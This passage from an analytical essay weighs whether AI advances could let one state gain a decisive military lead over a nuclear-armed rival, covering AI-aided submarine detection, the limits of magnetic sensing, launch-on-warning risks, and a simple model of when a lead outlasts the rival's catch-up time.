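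### Whether better sensing could make a strike possible

Weisiger's first reason depends on technology that AI could change. The difficulty of finding submarines is central to the deterrence of three NATO countries and Russia, according to Pruet and colleagues. Researchers are already using AI to pick out a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise and to combine it with other kinds of data. AI is also beginning to help search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors more practical at sea. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

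More sensitive magnetic sensors would extend detection range less than their sensitivity suggests, because the magnetic disturbance from a submarine weakens with roughly the cube of the distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive can detect the submarine only about 2.2 times as far away. Detecting it ten times as far away would require a sensor a thousand times as sensitive, and the sea also produces magnetic noise that can obscure the signal. An attacker would probably need a huge network of sensors or a different way of finding submarines. Building such a network would take years and be hard to hide.

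A defender could keep its submarines in waters that its own forces protect, build more mobile launchers and decoys, or jam and destroy the sensors. New submarines take many years to build, so a sudden advance in sensing might come before they were ready. A government that feared for its submarines could change its orders much faster, telling its forces to launch as soon as they detected an attack. This would restore much of the deterrent, but it would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

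Better sensing would weaken deterrence most if it made a leader overconfident. Pruet and colleagues warn that a clearer view of an opponent can encourage adventurism. A leader whose AI reported tracking every launcher might not know that it had missed one. Weisiger assumes rational leaders, and his argument is less reassuring if a leader misjudges the odds or believes that waiting would be worse.

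Nuclear deterrence also does not cover every dispute. Weisiger accepts that great powers fight over interests for which neither would risk its cities. In such a war, an AI lead could bring a decisive victory, though one far short of world domination.

### When a lead would outrun absorption

Let g be the number of months by which the leader gets a new capability first, and let f be how much longer the follower takes to field it once it has it. If the leader needs b months to build enough of the new weapon after first fielding it, and w months to win with it, the lead lasts long enough only if

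g + f > b + w

Suppose the gap is seven months, both armies field new weapons equally quickly, and the leader needs a year to build its force and two months to win. That takes 14 months, twice as long as the lead, so the opponent would catch up before the leader could win. If AI cut the building time to four months, the leader would win with a month to spare. Even with a one-year build, it could win if the follower took eight months longer than the leader to field its own version. An effective countermeasure would shorten the lead by ending the advantage before the follower has a copy.

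The condition is easiest to meet for weapons that consist mainly of software, since b is close to zero. Undisclosed software flaws or a broken cipher could be ready for use within days, although the victim may also be able to repair the damage quickly. The condition is hardest to meet for ships, aircraft and missiles, unless AI speeds up mining, manufacturing and testing as much as design.

To keep its lead through several rounds of copying and countermeasures, a country would have to make a large share of the advances itself and keep them secret, or earn enough from AI to outbuild its rival even after the ideas had spread. It would have to do this without provoking sabotage or an attack while the rival could still succeed. A country that managed all of this could probably win a limited war against a nuclear-armed near-peer. It could not safely demand surrender unless it also knew where all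 the rival's launchers were and could stop almost every missile, and it would have no way to test these abilities before the attack.
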